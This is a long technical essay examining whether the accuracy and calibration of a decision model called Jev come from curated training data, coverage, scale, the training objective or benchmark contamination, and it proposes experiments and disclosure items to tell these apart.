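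Not every open imitation is independent evidence. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that one of them, AutoTrust-JEV-27B, learned partly from probabilities that Jev had produced. That model may therefore have inherited whatever Jev's training data contributed.

### What outsiders have inferred about Jev's design

TypeSafe has not published details of Jev's architecture or of what Almeida calls its "parallel sampler", which returns all the answers at once. Others have therefore tried to reconstruct the design.

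For *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) sent about 10,000 requests to Jev and measured, among other things, how response times grew with input length and what happened when the questions changed order. Hume infers that Jev is a language model adapted for decisions, which reads the user's text once, processes each question separately against that text, and turns its internal representation into probabilities without generating text. Hume also suspects that each token uses only part of the network, but calls this the least certain part of the account and the whole account speculative.

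Other accounts differ. Hume describes a causal network, in which each position can use only the text before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a network that uses text in both directions and attributes this to TypeSafe, although Tang and Zheng list the architecture as unpublished. In *Language Models for Text Classification*, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) offers what he calls an educated guess at the method. He first thought he could easily build such a classifier himself, but then found that Jev worked better than he had expected.

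The direction of reading may matter little for accuracy. When Geuter and colleagues trained the same 31-billion-parameter model both ways, the scores differed by 0.2 points, with a margin of error of 1.1.

If Hume is right that Jev began as a general language model, its coverage comes largely from that model's training data, and TypeSafe's own data may only have taught it to answer in a new format. In October, TypeSafe AI revealed that the version released in September had always been able to process images, which is unusual for a model trained from scratch to sort text. This fits Hume's account but doesn't prove it. Response times can't show what data a network learned from, so a reconstruction based on them can't show whether TypeSafe curated its data.

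### Image models that depend less on the mix

Some of the evidence against curation comes from CLIP, which also provided the best evidence for it. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) trained CLIP models on six public sources of captioned images, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and a library of stock photographs, and tested how well their accuracy held up when the images changed, for example from photographs to sketches. No source was best for every kind of change, so the more carefully selected collections did not always do best. Models trained on a mix of sources tended to hold up less well than the model trained on the best single source.

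The second finding counts against the view that wider coverage always helps, since a mixture of sources covers more than any one of them. But Nguyen and colleagues concluded that simply gathering more web data is a poor strategy and that developers should design their datasets, and a defender of curation would agree. The study does refute the idea that a curated source is better for every use.

The other objection concerns how common each class is. Wen and colleagues asked in 2024 why a class's frequency affects CLIP's accuracy on that class less than it affects an ordinary supervised classifier's. Much of the difference comes from the training task. A supervised classifier scores every training image against every class, so a class that makes up one image in 100,000 is almost always the wrong answer, and training keeps pushing its score down. CLIP only has to match each image with the right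 caption in the current batch. A rare class competes only in the few batches that contain one of its captions, so common classes suppress it less.

A training objective can thus partly replace balancing the data by hand, but not entirely. Udandarao and colleagues found that CLIP still gained from more examples of a concept, and Xu and colleagues found that it gained from balanced captions. Wen and colleagues also found that CLIP became more robust when its training data was larger, had more descriptive captions and covered a broader range of concepts.

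### Learning about real tables from invented ones

TabPFN is harder to reconcile with the claim that a model does well only in areas its training data cover. It classifies rows of tables, which might describe bank customers or suspicious websites, and its developers train it on huge numbers of artificial tables that don't describe anything real. It was still among the best on real tables in the comparison by Manokhin and Grønhaug.

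Its training goes as follows, according to McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*:

1. A program draws a random set of cause-and-effect rules that link the columns of a table to each other and to a label.
2. It generates rows that follow those rules.
3. The network receives some of the rows with their labels, plus a row whose label is hidden, and gives a probability for each possible label.
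4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the log loss, and the program starts again with new rules.

A network that does well at this has learned to work out from a few labelled rows which rules probably produced them. To use it on a real table, a user supplies labelled rows along with the new ones, and the network predicts the new labels without any change to its weights. With D for the labelled rows and φ for a set of rules, the network approximates

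$$P(y \mid x, D) \propto \int P(y \mid x, \phi)\,P(D \mid \phi)\,P(\phi)\,d\phi$$

This is a weighted average of the predictions each set of rules would make. A set gets more weight if it fits the labelled rows well (P(D | φ)) and if the program generated it often (P(φ)).

The training sample affects the probability through the last factor. Suppose the program has only two rules. Under one, 80% of rows are positive, and under the other 20% are. A user supplies three labelled rows, two of them positive, a result four times as likely under the first rule. If the program used both rules equally often in training, the probability that the next row is positive is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it used the second rule nine times as often as the first, the probability with the same three rows is 0.38. With 30 labelled rows, 20 of them positive, the probability is 0.80 in both cases.

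The proportions in the artificial data bias TabPFN's probabilities much as the share of spam in a training sample biases a spam filter, but the bias fades as the user supplies more labelled rows. TabPFN shows that a model can learn a general skill from data that represent no particular domain, and then get the facts about a domain, including the base rate, from its user. It therefore doesn't show that a model can classify without examples in a domain missing from its training data, and a user of Jev usually supplies no examples.

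McDowell and colleagues gave TabPFN-2.5 between 100 and 1,000 labelled rows from eleven real yes/no tasks. The rarer label made up 5% to 30% of those rows but always half of the test cases. The network was right on only 44.6% of cases with whichever label it handled worse. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to the rare label's share of the supplied rows raised that figure to 72.9%. Discarding rows of the common label raised it to 73.7%, while repeating rows of the rare label lowered it to 25.9%.

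McDowell and colleagues call this a key failure of such models, and it matters to someone who wants to detect a rare disease, but it isn't a sign that artificial training data make the probabilities worse. If 10% of the supplied rows are positive and half of the test cases are, the label-shift formula turns an output of 0.10 into 0.50, so the threshold should be 0.10. A perfectly calibrated classifier trained on the same rows would show the same bias towards the common label. TabPFN was well calibrated when the supplied rows were balanced, like the test. It also ranked cases less well when the rare label had few rows, but any method would.

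### Can the claim still be false?

A determined defender could argue that TabPFN's artificial tables are also curated data, in an unusually pure form, because a person designed every one of their properties. Somebody wrote the program that generates the tables, and the rules they chose determine what the network can learn to recognise. McDowell and colleagues themselves say that the network's predictions follow the structure of those rules.

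That is a fair description of TabPFN. But if a generator counts as curation, and so do the instructions written for a chatbot and the filter that removes junk from a web crawl, then every large model has been trained on curated data. The claim that Jev's developers curated its data would be certain to be true, but it would explain nothing, because it's equally true of the models that do badly. The developers of Evo-1, the DNA model that did poorly on animals and plants, also chose its data.

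The claim can be proved false only if it specifies the kind of selection. One version is that a general classifier needs data that someone chose or wrote for classification. The open models are evidence against this, since Gemma 4 31B roughly matches Jev even though the people who tested it didn't choose or write any such data. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Google may have put thousands of classification tasks into Gemma's instruction tuning. Cook and Song point out that outsiders can't check the training data of either the open models or Jev.

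A weaker version of the explanation is that a general classifier needs some kind of instruction data on top of web text. This claim could also have turned out false, and Gemma's 15-point gain from instruction tuning supports it. But it applies to nearly every chatbot on the market, so TypeSafe deserves no particular credit for it.

Jev's median lead over an ordinary open model is 1 point, so there is less to explain than the usual argument assumes, which is that Jev is ahead because TypeSafe chose its data better than others did. Jev does have large leads on a handful of tasks, mainly exam questions, sentence puzzles and reading in less common languages. Better data could explain those, but so could a larger network, or training data that contained the test questions.

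## How much of the performance could be test questions seen in training?

Most of the evidence for Jev's breadth comes from public benchmarks, and many of their questions and answers have been on the web for years. If Jev's training data included some of these questions or near copies of them, which researchers call contamination, part of its accuracy may come from memorized answers.

Contamination looks like good performance in many domains. If a model can answer 60% of a set of exam questions without memorization and has memorized the answers to a random fifth of them, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. Memorization also makes the model's probabilities look better than they are. If the model gives its top answers a probability of 0.9 but gets only 70% of unfamiliar questions right, its ECE on those questions is 0.20. If it has memorized half of a test and gives the memorized answers a probability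 of 1.0, its ECE on the whole test is 0.10. A company using the model on mail that was never in the training data would still get an ECE of 0.20.

Contamination weakens the evidence on both sides of the argument about curation. If it explains Jev's results, Jev has less breadth for curated data to explain. Contamination is also the extreme case of training data that match the test, so some of the evidence that accuracy depends on coverage might only be evidence of copying. The sceptics' best evidence is that open models such as Gemma and Qwen come close to Jev, but those models may have seen the questions too.

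### Jev's odd result on exam questions

MMLU is a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions from many school and university subjects. TypeSafe AI lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, and Jev answers without writing out any steps, so Deußer and colleagues expected it to do badly in subjects that need calculation. It did badly on C-Eval, a similar benchmark in Chinese, scoring 59.6% in high-school mathematics and 69.9% in advanced mathematics. But on MMLU it scored 96.0% in college mathematics, 96.0% in abstract algebra and 99.0% in college physics.

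| Accuracy | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, calculation-heavy subjects | 94.3% | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| MMLU, other subjects | 91.3% | 83.0% | 69.8% |
| C-Eval, calculation-heavy subjects | 81.4% | 74.4% | 46.2% |
| C-Eval, other subjects | 84.9% | 81.2% | 56.6% |

Jev is the only one of the three models that scores higher on MMLU's calculation-heavy subjects than on its other subjects. Language doesn't explain this, since a weakness in Chinese would lower both C-Eval scores but wouldn't reverse the order of the two MMLU scores. Easy calculation questions don't explain it either, because both open models score much lower on MMLU's calculation questions than on the rest.

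Deußer and colleagues ran two tests on the 2,207 calculation-heavy questions. They first moved each answer option to a different letter, so that a model that had only learned the letter of each correct answer would fail. Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%. They then removed the question and showed only the subject and the four options. Jev's accuracy fell to 31.5%, compared with 25% for guessing, so Jev wasn't inferring the answers from the options alone or recalling them from sets of options it had memorized. Both open models showed the same pattern.

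Neither probe can detect whether a model has memorized which answer text belongs to which question. Rotating the options leaves both texts intact, and removing the question removes the cue the model would use to recall the answer. A model that had memorized question-answer pairs would therefore produce Jev's results, and so would one that could do the calculations in a single step. Deußer and colleagues still consider training exposure the most plausible explanation, because the open models' results show that the questions are hard to answer in one step. They can't confirm it without Jev's training data.

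The anomaly itself accounts for little of Jev's MMLU score. If Jev had done 8.3 points worse on the calculation-heavy subjects than on the others, as Qwen did, it would have answered about 250 fewer questions correctly, and its overall score would have been 90.0% instead of 91.8%. But if Jev's training data also contained the other MMLU questions, this comparison wouldn't show it.

### Can Jev calculate?

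Jev's results on other tests suggest that it is unlikely to have a general talent for calculation. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) compared Jev with 19 language models. Jev had the best score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, but was far below the median of the leading models on AQuA-RAT and MathQA, two collections of mathematical word problems. Even small general-purpose models solved some of these word problems that Jev couldn't. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) sorted 1,131 real decisions by how much reasoning they need. Jev's accuracy was 99% on those that take fewer than 250 tokens of reasoning and 50% on those that take more than 4,000.

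Jev might have gotten some MMLU questions right by estimating the answers, without having seen the questions in training. Duan and colleagues gave it two sets of 100 newly written calculation tasks. It was exactly right on 44% of the first set and 39% of the second, but within one of the right answer on 97% and 73%. When an exam's wrong options are far from the right one, an estimate that close is often enough to pick correctly. It's harder to see how estimating would help with abstract algebra.

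When a model does well on calculation questions in MMLU but not on other calculation tests, it seems more likely to have seen the MMLU questions in training than to have learned to calculate. But AQuA-RAT and MathQA are also old public benchmarks, so Jev's poor results on them suggest that TypeSafe did not train it on every test it could find.

### Retraining image models without the near copies

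Researchers can't remove MMLU from Jev's training data and train it again, but they have done the equivalent with CLIP, an image-text model. CLIP is much better at recognising sketches than classifiers trained on ImageNet's photographs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) asked whether this is because CLIP's training images include near copies of the test sketches. They found near duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches in LAION-400M, a public set of captioned web images, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates, compared with 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

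To find out how much the close matches contributed, they built a training set that was no closer to the test than ImageNet is:

1. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, using the similarity between the lists of numbers that a CLIP model produces for two images.
2. They removed every image from CLIP's training data that was more similar to the test image than that one.
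3. They trained CLIP from scratch on the rest and tested it again.

The starting set had 201 million pairs, including ImageNet's own training images. "Renditions" are pictures such as paintings and cartoons of ImageNet's objects.

| Images removed from training | Number removed | Accuracy on sketches | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Those too close to the test sketches | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
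| Those too close to the test renditions | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Those too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

On the other four test sets, removing the close matches changed accuracy by less than 1% of its value. An ImageNet classifier that did as well as CLIP on ordinary photographs would recognise only about 14% of the sketches, about 36 points below CLIP. Removing the close matches reduced this advantage by 5.4 points, or 15%.

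This result rules out near copies as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that CLIP can recognise sketches without having trained on any. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed very similar dog sketches but left sketches of cats and chairs. When the same group later trained CLIP only on natural images, most of its advantage disappeared. The two experiments suggest that CLIP needs images of the same kind as the test images, but not copies of them, which supports the explanation based on coverage.

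Udandarao and colleagues ran a similar check but removed a quarter of the training data, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues had removed about 4% for the sketches. Accuracy still tracked the number of training examples after the cut. It fell a lot overall, but a cut of that size also removes a lot of relevant material that merely resembles the tests, so the fall isn't evidence that the earlier accuracy came from copies.

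Mayilvahanan and colleagues also did the reverse and removed the images least similar to six benchmarks. CLIP trained on the remaining 100 million images roughly matched the model trained on 200 million. Selecting training images by their similarity to the benchmarks involves no deliberate copying, but it would make a model look better on those six benchmarks than on a user's own photographs.

### Memory in language models

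The image result may understate the problem for exam questions, because a web copy of an exam question often includes the exact answer, while a copy of a sketch comes with whatever caption its uploader typed. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested this kind of copying in language models by adding copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, to their web training text. Scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, while further training on fresh text reduced the effect. Gemma 4 31B has about 90 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, which had 344 million, so memorization could matter more there, although a large model's training data also contain much more fresh text.

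When the training text is public, anyone can search it for test questions. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* reports how much of each benchmark occurs in several open collections of training text. But such searches are best at finding exact copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) notes that developers usually remove exact copies, but that questions equivalent to the test questions and worded differently are extremely hard to detect. These may not be leaks, since two people can write the same exercise independently.

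Geuter and colleagues incidentally measured a mild form of overlap between training and test data, because one program generated some of the questions in each. When they left that program's questions out of the training data, Gemma's score was 1.8 points lower, about a fifth of its gain from training.

For closed models, testers have to look for signs of memorization in the models' output. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed models only the answer choices of 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write the missing question. A separate language model judged whether the result matched the original. The two best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%.

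On average, the models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. If that whole difference came from memory, a model that reconstructs a quarter of the questions would gain about 2 points overall. For every model, the largest group of questions was the ones it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct. However, a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive answer choices, and it can fail to reconstruct one it has seen. Nobody can run this test on Jev, because it writes no text.

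### Changed, new and private questions

Deußer and colleagues say the decisive test of Jev's MMLU result would be to change the numbers in calculation problems, which they leave to future work. Suppose a question asks for the speed of a train that covers 120 km in 1.5 hours, which is 80 km/h. A tester changes the distance to 150 km, so the answer becomes 100 km/h, and keeps 80 km/h among the options. A model that can calculate does about as well as before, while one that remembers the question tends to choose 80 km/h. New numbers can also make a problem harder, so the tester should give both versions to other models for comparison.

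*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies a detector by Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The detector relies on their finding that showing a model a few examples from a dataset usually raises its confidence on further examples, but may lower it if the dataset was in its training data. In four small open models, the examples lowered confidence on 21.2% to 78.1% of the original GSM8K problems. They lowered it on 0.0% of the problems in every model when the arithmetic operators had new meanings but the wording and numbers stayed the same.

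The paper's conclusion that the models had memorized the original text is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Examples with redefined operators teach a model rules it couldn't otherwise know, so they should raise its confidence whether or not it has seen the original problems.

Questions written after a model's training avoid exact copies altogether. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, recall a well-known case in which GPT-4 solved all of ten programming problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones. For Jev, the closest equivalent is the test by Geuter and colleagues, since they wrote most of its 2,352 questions after Jev's release. Jev and Gemma 4 31B, which had no additional training beyond a fitted temperature, both had a chance-corrected accuracy of 71.9 out of 100 on it. On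 older public benchmarks Jev was often ahead:

| Benchmark | Jev | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 84.0% | 70.3% |
| WinoGrande | 92.2% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 91.8% | 85.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 98.7% | 98.7% |

Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would more general knowledge, which is how Geuter and colleagues explain it. Developers could also have trained on the official training questions that several of these benchmarks provide, which they may do without using the test questions. When Geuter and colleagues trained on such questions, among many others, Gemma's score rose by 2.0 points on MMLU and 2.6 on WinoGrande, and Qwen3.6-27B's rose by 3.6 and 5.6 points.

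The remaining option is to test on private questions. JevBench has published only 231 of its questions, and its maintainers test each system on a separate draw of items. In November 2026 Jev scored 77.1 on the JevBench leaderboard, about the same as a fine-tuned open model with 4 billion parameters (77.3), while the best open system scored 89.5. The open models were trained for this format, so their lead doesn't show that Jev's public scores are inflated. A private test of a commercial model becomes less private with use, because testers have to send the questions to the company's servers.

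### How much of Jev's record is at risk?

Some of Jev's failures are evidence against widespread contamination. It sorted tweets by emotion only slightly better than Qwen did. The labels for those tweets are public, and a model that had memorized them would repeat them, however arbitrary they are. Jev is also very unlikely to have memorized all of the reading test Belebele, because it did poorly on the same questions in languages such as Nigerian Fulfulde, though it may have seen the English part.

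Jev's large leads over Qwen3.8-27B on old English benchmarks, above all WinoGrande, are the results most open to doubt. WinoGrande's test answers are secret, so Deußer and colleagues used its validation questions, whose answers are public. Jev also had large leads on MMLU and on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, where it led by 6.4 points. If memorization explained all three leads, Jev would still be ahead on 24 of the 37 datasets, and its median lead would fall from 1 point to 0.7.

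That calculation doesn't measure the effect of questions that both models had seen, which would raise both scores without affecting the gap. The newly written questions are better evidence on that point, and both Jev and Gemma did well on them. But language models wrote most of those questions, and a panel of three other models had to confirm the answers, so the set may leave out cases that users send but models find confusing.

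## What evidence would settle the question?

Jev's public results fit at least five explanations: representative training data, mere coverage, scale (a large network and a great deal of text, whoever chose it), a training objective that produces good probabilities from ordinary data, and contamination. Experiments that change one thing at a time can distinguish between these, but a single benchmark score can't. The table shows what to expect if one explanation alone accounted for the results.

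| Change | Representative data | Coverage | Scale | Training objective | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on curated, random and skewed samples of equal size | Random sample gives the best probabilities | Curated sample is best on rare kinds of case | Little difference | Little difference | The sample with the test questions wins |
| Remove one domain from training | Everything gets worse there | Accuracy and ranking fall there | Small fall | Accuracy falls, calibration holds | Only old questions suffer |
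| Change the proportions, keep every kind of case | Probabilities get worse | Accuracy and ranking hold | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Change only the base rate in the test | Calibration is best at the users' base rate | Best at some other rate | Best at some other rate | Best at the rate in the tasks used for training | Little effect, as memorized answers get probabilities near 0 or 1 |
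| Change the network's size or the loss, same data | Little change | Little change | Larger network is much better | Ordinary log loss is much worse | Larger network memorizes more |
| Test on new private data | Good if the user's proportions match | Good on the kinds covered | Good | Good, including calibration | Worse than on old public data |

In the first row, the random sample is the representative one because it comes from the same population as the test cases. Several of these causes probably affect a real model, and the useful result is how much each contributes.

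### Train one recipe on different samples

The most direct experiment fixes the network, the number of examples and the training settings, and varies only the choice of examples, as the DataComp project did for image-text models. For decision models, most of the materials are public. Geuter and colleagues released their 261,561 training questions and their code. However, the largest part of their collection takes at most 2,094 questions from each of 79 public tasks, so a random draw from it would already be nearly balanced. An experimenter should go back to the original datasets, which differ in size, and proceed as follows:

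1. Pool the questions from all 79 tasks and set some aside at random as test cases. The pool stands in for the deployment population.
2. Draw three training samples of 50,000 questions from the rest. The random sample keeps the pool's proportions. The curated one takes the same number from each task and drops doubtful labels. The skewed one takes four fifths of its questions from ten tasks.
3. Train the same open model on each sample, at least three times with different random seeds.
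4. Compare accuracy, AUROC and calibration on the test cases, overall and for each task.

Further runs should keep every task in every sample and change only the proportions. For example, the answer might be yes for half the yes/no questions in one sample and a tenth in another. If coverage is enough for good ranking, classifiers trained on the two samples will have nearly the same AUROC, but their probabilities will differ by about the amount the label-shift formula gives.

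This design tests only the last stage of training, because the open model has already learned from data that its developer chose. Testing the earlier stages requires training a model from scratch, which few groups can afford for a model the size of Gemma 4 31B.

Partial versions of the experiment exist, but their results are hard to interpret. When Geuter and colleagues left out about 50,000 questions that language models had labelled, Gemma's score fell from 84.4 to 82.5. That drop is within the 2.2-point margin of error, so the questions may have made no difference. Removing them also made the sample smaller, which could itself have lowered the score.

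*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compares the open decision model Nimble-9B with Qwen3.5-9B, the model it was built from. The two differ only in a small set of added weights, which Nimble's developer trained on 2,676 synthetic examples. The added weights lowered the ECE on requests to a home assistant by 0.042. But on sentences from financial news they lowered the F1 score, averaged over the labels, by 12 points, mainly because Nimble labeled many neutral sentences positive. A few thousand chosen examples can therefore help in one domain and do harm in another, but the comparison doesn't show what a different choice of examples would have done.

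The same study shows that the prompt format can distort such comparisons. Another open model, Tev1-4B, beat its starting model by 10 points on the financial sentences when both received prompts in Tev1's training format. The lead disappeared in two generic formats. Any test of training data should use a format that favours neither model.

### Pinocchio's mixture of sources

Pinocchio, a small model that judges other models' answers, provides a clearer case. It reads a question and an answer and gives the probability that the answer is correct. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained it with three mixtures of answers and tested each version on answers from eleven language models that had contributed nothing to the training data:

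| Source of the training answers | AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Four strong models | 0.649 |
| The same four and GPT-5-mini | 0.778 |
| The same five, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 | 0.814 |

Strong models make few mistakes, so their answers give Pinocchio few examples to learn from. The weaker models' answers added mistakes, probably of the kinds that other weak models make, as the coverage explanation predicts.

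The mixtures also differ in size. Judging by the counts for the final training set, the additions raised the number of answers from 19,505 to 32,419. Size probably explains little of the gain, because 5,000 examples gave 96% of the full performance in a separate test. But that test used answers from familiar models, and more data might help more with unfamiliar ones. An experiment that controls for size would replace some of the strong models' answers with weaker models' answers and keep the total at 19,505.

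An earlier comparison is harder to interpret. Versions of Pinocchio trained on one model's answers had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.76 on other models, while one trained on three models' answers had 0.878. Hayes and colleagues point out that the number of training examples changed along with their variety. The three-source version was also tested only on models whose answers it had trained on. Training on two sources and testing on the third gave an average AUROC of 0.843.

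### Remove one domain

To test whether a classifier needs training data from a domain to perform well on it, a developer can replace that domain's training questions with the same number from other domains and retrain. The developer should report accuracy, AUROC and calibration separately for the removed domain, because an average over all domains could hide a drop in performance there.

The result depends heavily on what the developer leaves out of the training data. Hayes and colleagues divided their 20 benchmarks into four groups of five and left out one group at a time. AUROC was nearly the same on the missing benchmarks (0.875) as on the others (0.877), but some missing benchmarks resembled ones still in the training data. For example, when they left out MathVista and MathVision, they kept MathVerse, which also tests mathematics with pictures. When they left out whole domains instead,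 ranking got worse and ECE was 0.271. Recalibrating on about 100 labelled cases from the missing domain lowered the ECE to 0.050 but couldn't restore the ranking.

The high ECE is the opposite of what Igoe and colleagues found when they held the base rate at 50% in every field. Pinocchio's domains have very different base rates, from 17% correct answers on one set of expert questions to 88% on a test of college subjects. Hayes and colleagues also preferred benchmarks that strong models get right 20% to 80% of the time, so that the training data would contain enough mistakes. That choice helps Pinocchio learn to rank answers, but other models' answers may contain a different proportion of mistakes. On four open models not in the training data, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.810, close to its usual level, while its ECE was 0.259.

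Removing a domain from the training data can also reveal differences between architectures. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Sequence Modeling Architecture Influence Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?*, trained small language models of several designs. When the training text mixed all domains, models that fitted it equally well also did about equally well on the test. When the models were trained only on general web pages and tested on scientific papers, code and forum posts, ordinary transformers did clearly better than several newer designs. An experiment on data therefore has to keep the architecture fixed. TypeSafe could also use this method to test its claim for its architecture, by training its own design and an ordinary one on the same restricted data.

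### Change only the base rate

A model that gives the same answer to the same input can't stay calibrated at every base rate, so under all five explanations its calibration will get worse when the base rate moves far enough. The informative result is the base rate at which its probabilities are best calibrated. If Jev's probabilities for spam are best calibrated on a mailbox that is half spam, its training sample probably didn't represent ordinary company mail.

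Iqbal and colleagues ran a test of this type on Jev and on DeBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned on each task's training data. For each of five datasets, they drew 50 random mixtures of labels, centred on the mixture in the training data, and resampled the test cases to match. Jev's ECE rose significantly more than DeBERTa's only on the financial sentences, where the difference was 0.017. Other draws of 50 mixtures gave differences between 0.003 and 0.017 for that dataset, and the average difference over 2,000 mixtures was at most 0.01 on every dataset.

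With stronger shifts, Jev's ECE rose more than DeBERTa's on all five datasets. On questions sorted by type, for example, Jev's rose by 0.024 and DeBERTa's by 0.004. A simple classifier based on word counts did worse than Jev on two datasets, so Jev isn't unusually sensitive to shifts. Moderate shifts added little error compared with what Jev already had, such as an ECE of 0.279 on hate speech.

These comparisons use top-label ECE, which covers only the label the model picks and can miss a base-rate error completely. They may therefore not be evidence against Molas, who argues that one set of probabilities can't suit users with different base rates. Suppose a filter always gives 0.90 to the label it picks and is right for 90% of spam and 90% of legitimate mail. If the share of spam rises from 50% to 80%, the filter is right about 97% of the emails it calls spam and 69% of those it calls legitimate.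 It is still right 90% of the time overall, so its top-label ECE stays at 0.

A decisive test would check separately whether each label's probability is too high or too low at base rates of, say, 5%, 20%, 50% and 80%. It would also need a control sample that is resampled in the same way but keeps its label shares unchanged, because Iqbal and colleagues found that resampling alone raised ECE by up to 0.014.

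### How many cases does a test need?

If a share p of n cases is positive, chance alone moves the observed share by a typical amount, the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives 100 emails a spam probability of about 0.60 and 70 of them turn out to be spam. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 0.046, so 0.70 is only about two standard errors from 0.60, which is barely enough to call the classifier miscalibrated. If the true share is 0.70, a test with 100 emails will miss the miscalibration nearly half the time.

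| Cases in the bin | Standard error at 0.70 | 95% range around 0.70 | Smallest gap from 0.60 that the test finds four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.61–0.79 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.023 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.014 |

Collecting ten times as many cases cuts the standard error by a factor of about 3.2. With 1,000 cases, the observed 0.70 is nearly seven standard errors from 0.60, and the test can usually detect a gap of 0.04. That is precise enough for most decisions about thresholds.

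If only 5% of a company's emails get a probability between 0.55 and 0.65, a random sample needs 20,000 emails to put 1,000 in that bin. The company can instead run the classifier on 20,000 unlabelled emails, which costs less than a dollar at the average price Deußer and colleagues paid per request, and label only the 1,000 that fall in the bin. Choosing emails by their score is selection on inputs, so it doesn't change the share of spam among emails with that score.

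The difference in accuracy between two models depends only on the questions that exactly one of them gets right. If those are 10% of the questions, a test needs about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of two percentage points, and about 8,000 to have the same chance of detecting a lead of one point. Jev's median lead over Qwen3.8-27B is one point, so many of the individual datasets are too small to establish a lead of that size. Geuter and colleagues estimated that chance alone typically moves a model's combined score for accuracy and calibration by about 3 points on the 231 public questions of JevBench.

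Jev also adds some noise. When Iqbal and colleagues sent it the same 500 examples from each dataset four times, it returned the same label for at least 96.4% of them, but identical probabilities for only 19.4% to 87.4%, depending on the dataset. The probabilities differed by up to 0.29. Its ECE varied by at most 0.012 between runs, so the noise matters more for single decisions than for averages.

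### Collect new data

Unpublished test cases that arose after a model was trained rule out contamination. A company could take 2,000 messages that arrived after Jev's release, have two people label them without seeing Jev's answers, and run a fixed version of Jev on them. It should also run an open model on the same messages. If Jev leads the open model by five points on old public questions but has no lead on the new messages, contamination is a plausible reason. If both models do worse on the new messages, those messages may be harder.

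Iqbal and colleagues give an example of this second case. Of the 1,076 test texts in their home-assistant dataset, 614 also appear in another public dataset, so they are more likely to be in a model's training data. Every system's F1 score was 2.2 to 5.9 points lower on the other 462 texts. This was true even of the word-count classifier, which was not trained on any of the test texts, so the 462 texts were probably just harder. Without that control, a tester might have attributed the difference to memorization.

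The list of options can also reveal the correct answer. Iqbal and colleagues first gave each request a list of options containing its correct intent and the most similar other intents. A classifier that saw only the options picked the correct one for 97.6% of the examples in one dataset, compared with about 5% for guessing, so they switched to fixed groups of options.

### What comparisons of finished models can show

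Training runs are expensive, so some researchers look for patterns among models that already exist. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open language models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's size, architecture, amount of training text and, where known, the shares of web pages, code, books and other sources. Then they trained decision trees to predict the models' scores on 12 benchmarks.

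On MMLU, an exam benchmark, guessing the median score for every model gave an average error of 12.3 points. Predicting scores from model size and the amount of training text cut the error to 4.0, and adding architecture and data features cut it to 3.5. Across the benchmarks, these extra features reduced the error by 3% to 28%. Scale therefore predicts most of the differences between these models, and the extra features add a modest amount. The data features are crude, though, because they show how much of the text came from the web but not how well it was filtered, and many developers never published the shares. With better records, curation might predict more of the differences.

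The regression can't show that data caused the differences. Developers who choose their text carefully may also have better engineers or train for longer, and newer models tend to use both newer data and newer methods. Liu and colleagues also note that developers decide which models to release, and that the sample includes few large models. The study leaves out instruction tuning, the stage that added 15 points to Gemma's score.

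Such a regression is more useful for choosing experiments. It suggested that 15% to 25% code balances programming and language tasks well, and that models trained on more web text tend to score worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Liu and colleagues then trained small, 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures, and the results mostly agreed. But by one measure, the model with 50% web text did slightly better on TruthfulQA than the one with 30%.

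### What would a developer have to disclose?

TypeSafe has published no model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's data, uses and test results, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026). It could answer most of the open questions without releasing the data themselves. The most useful items would be:

- the sources of the data, with the share of each domain and language
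- the share of yes answers among the yes/no questions, by type of task
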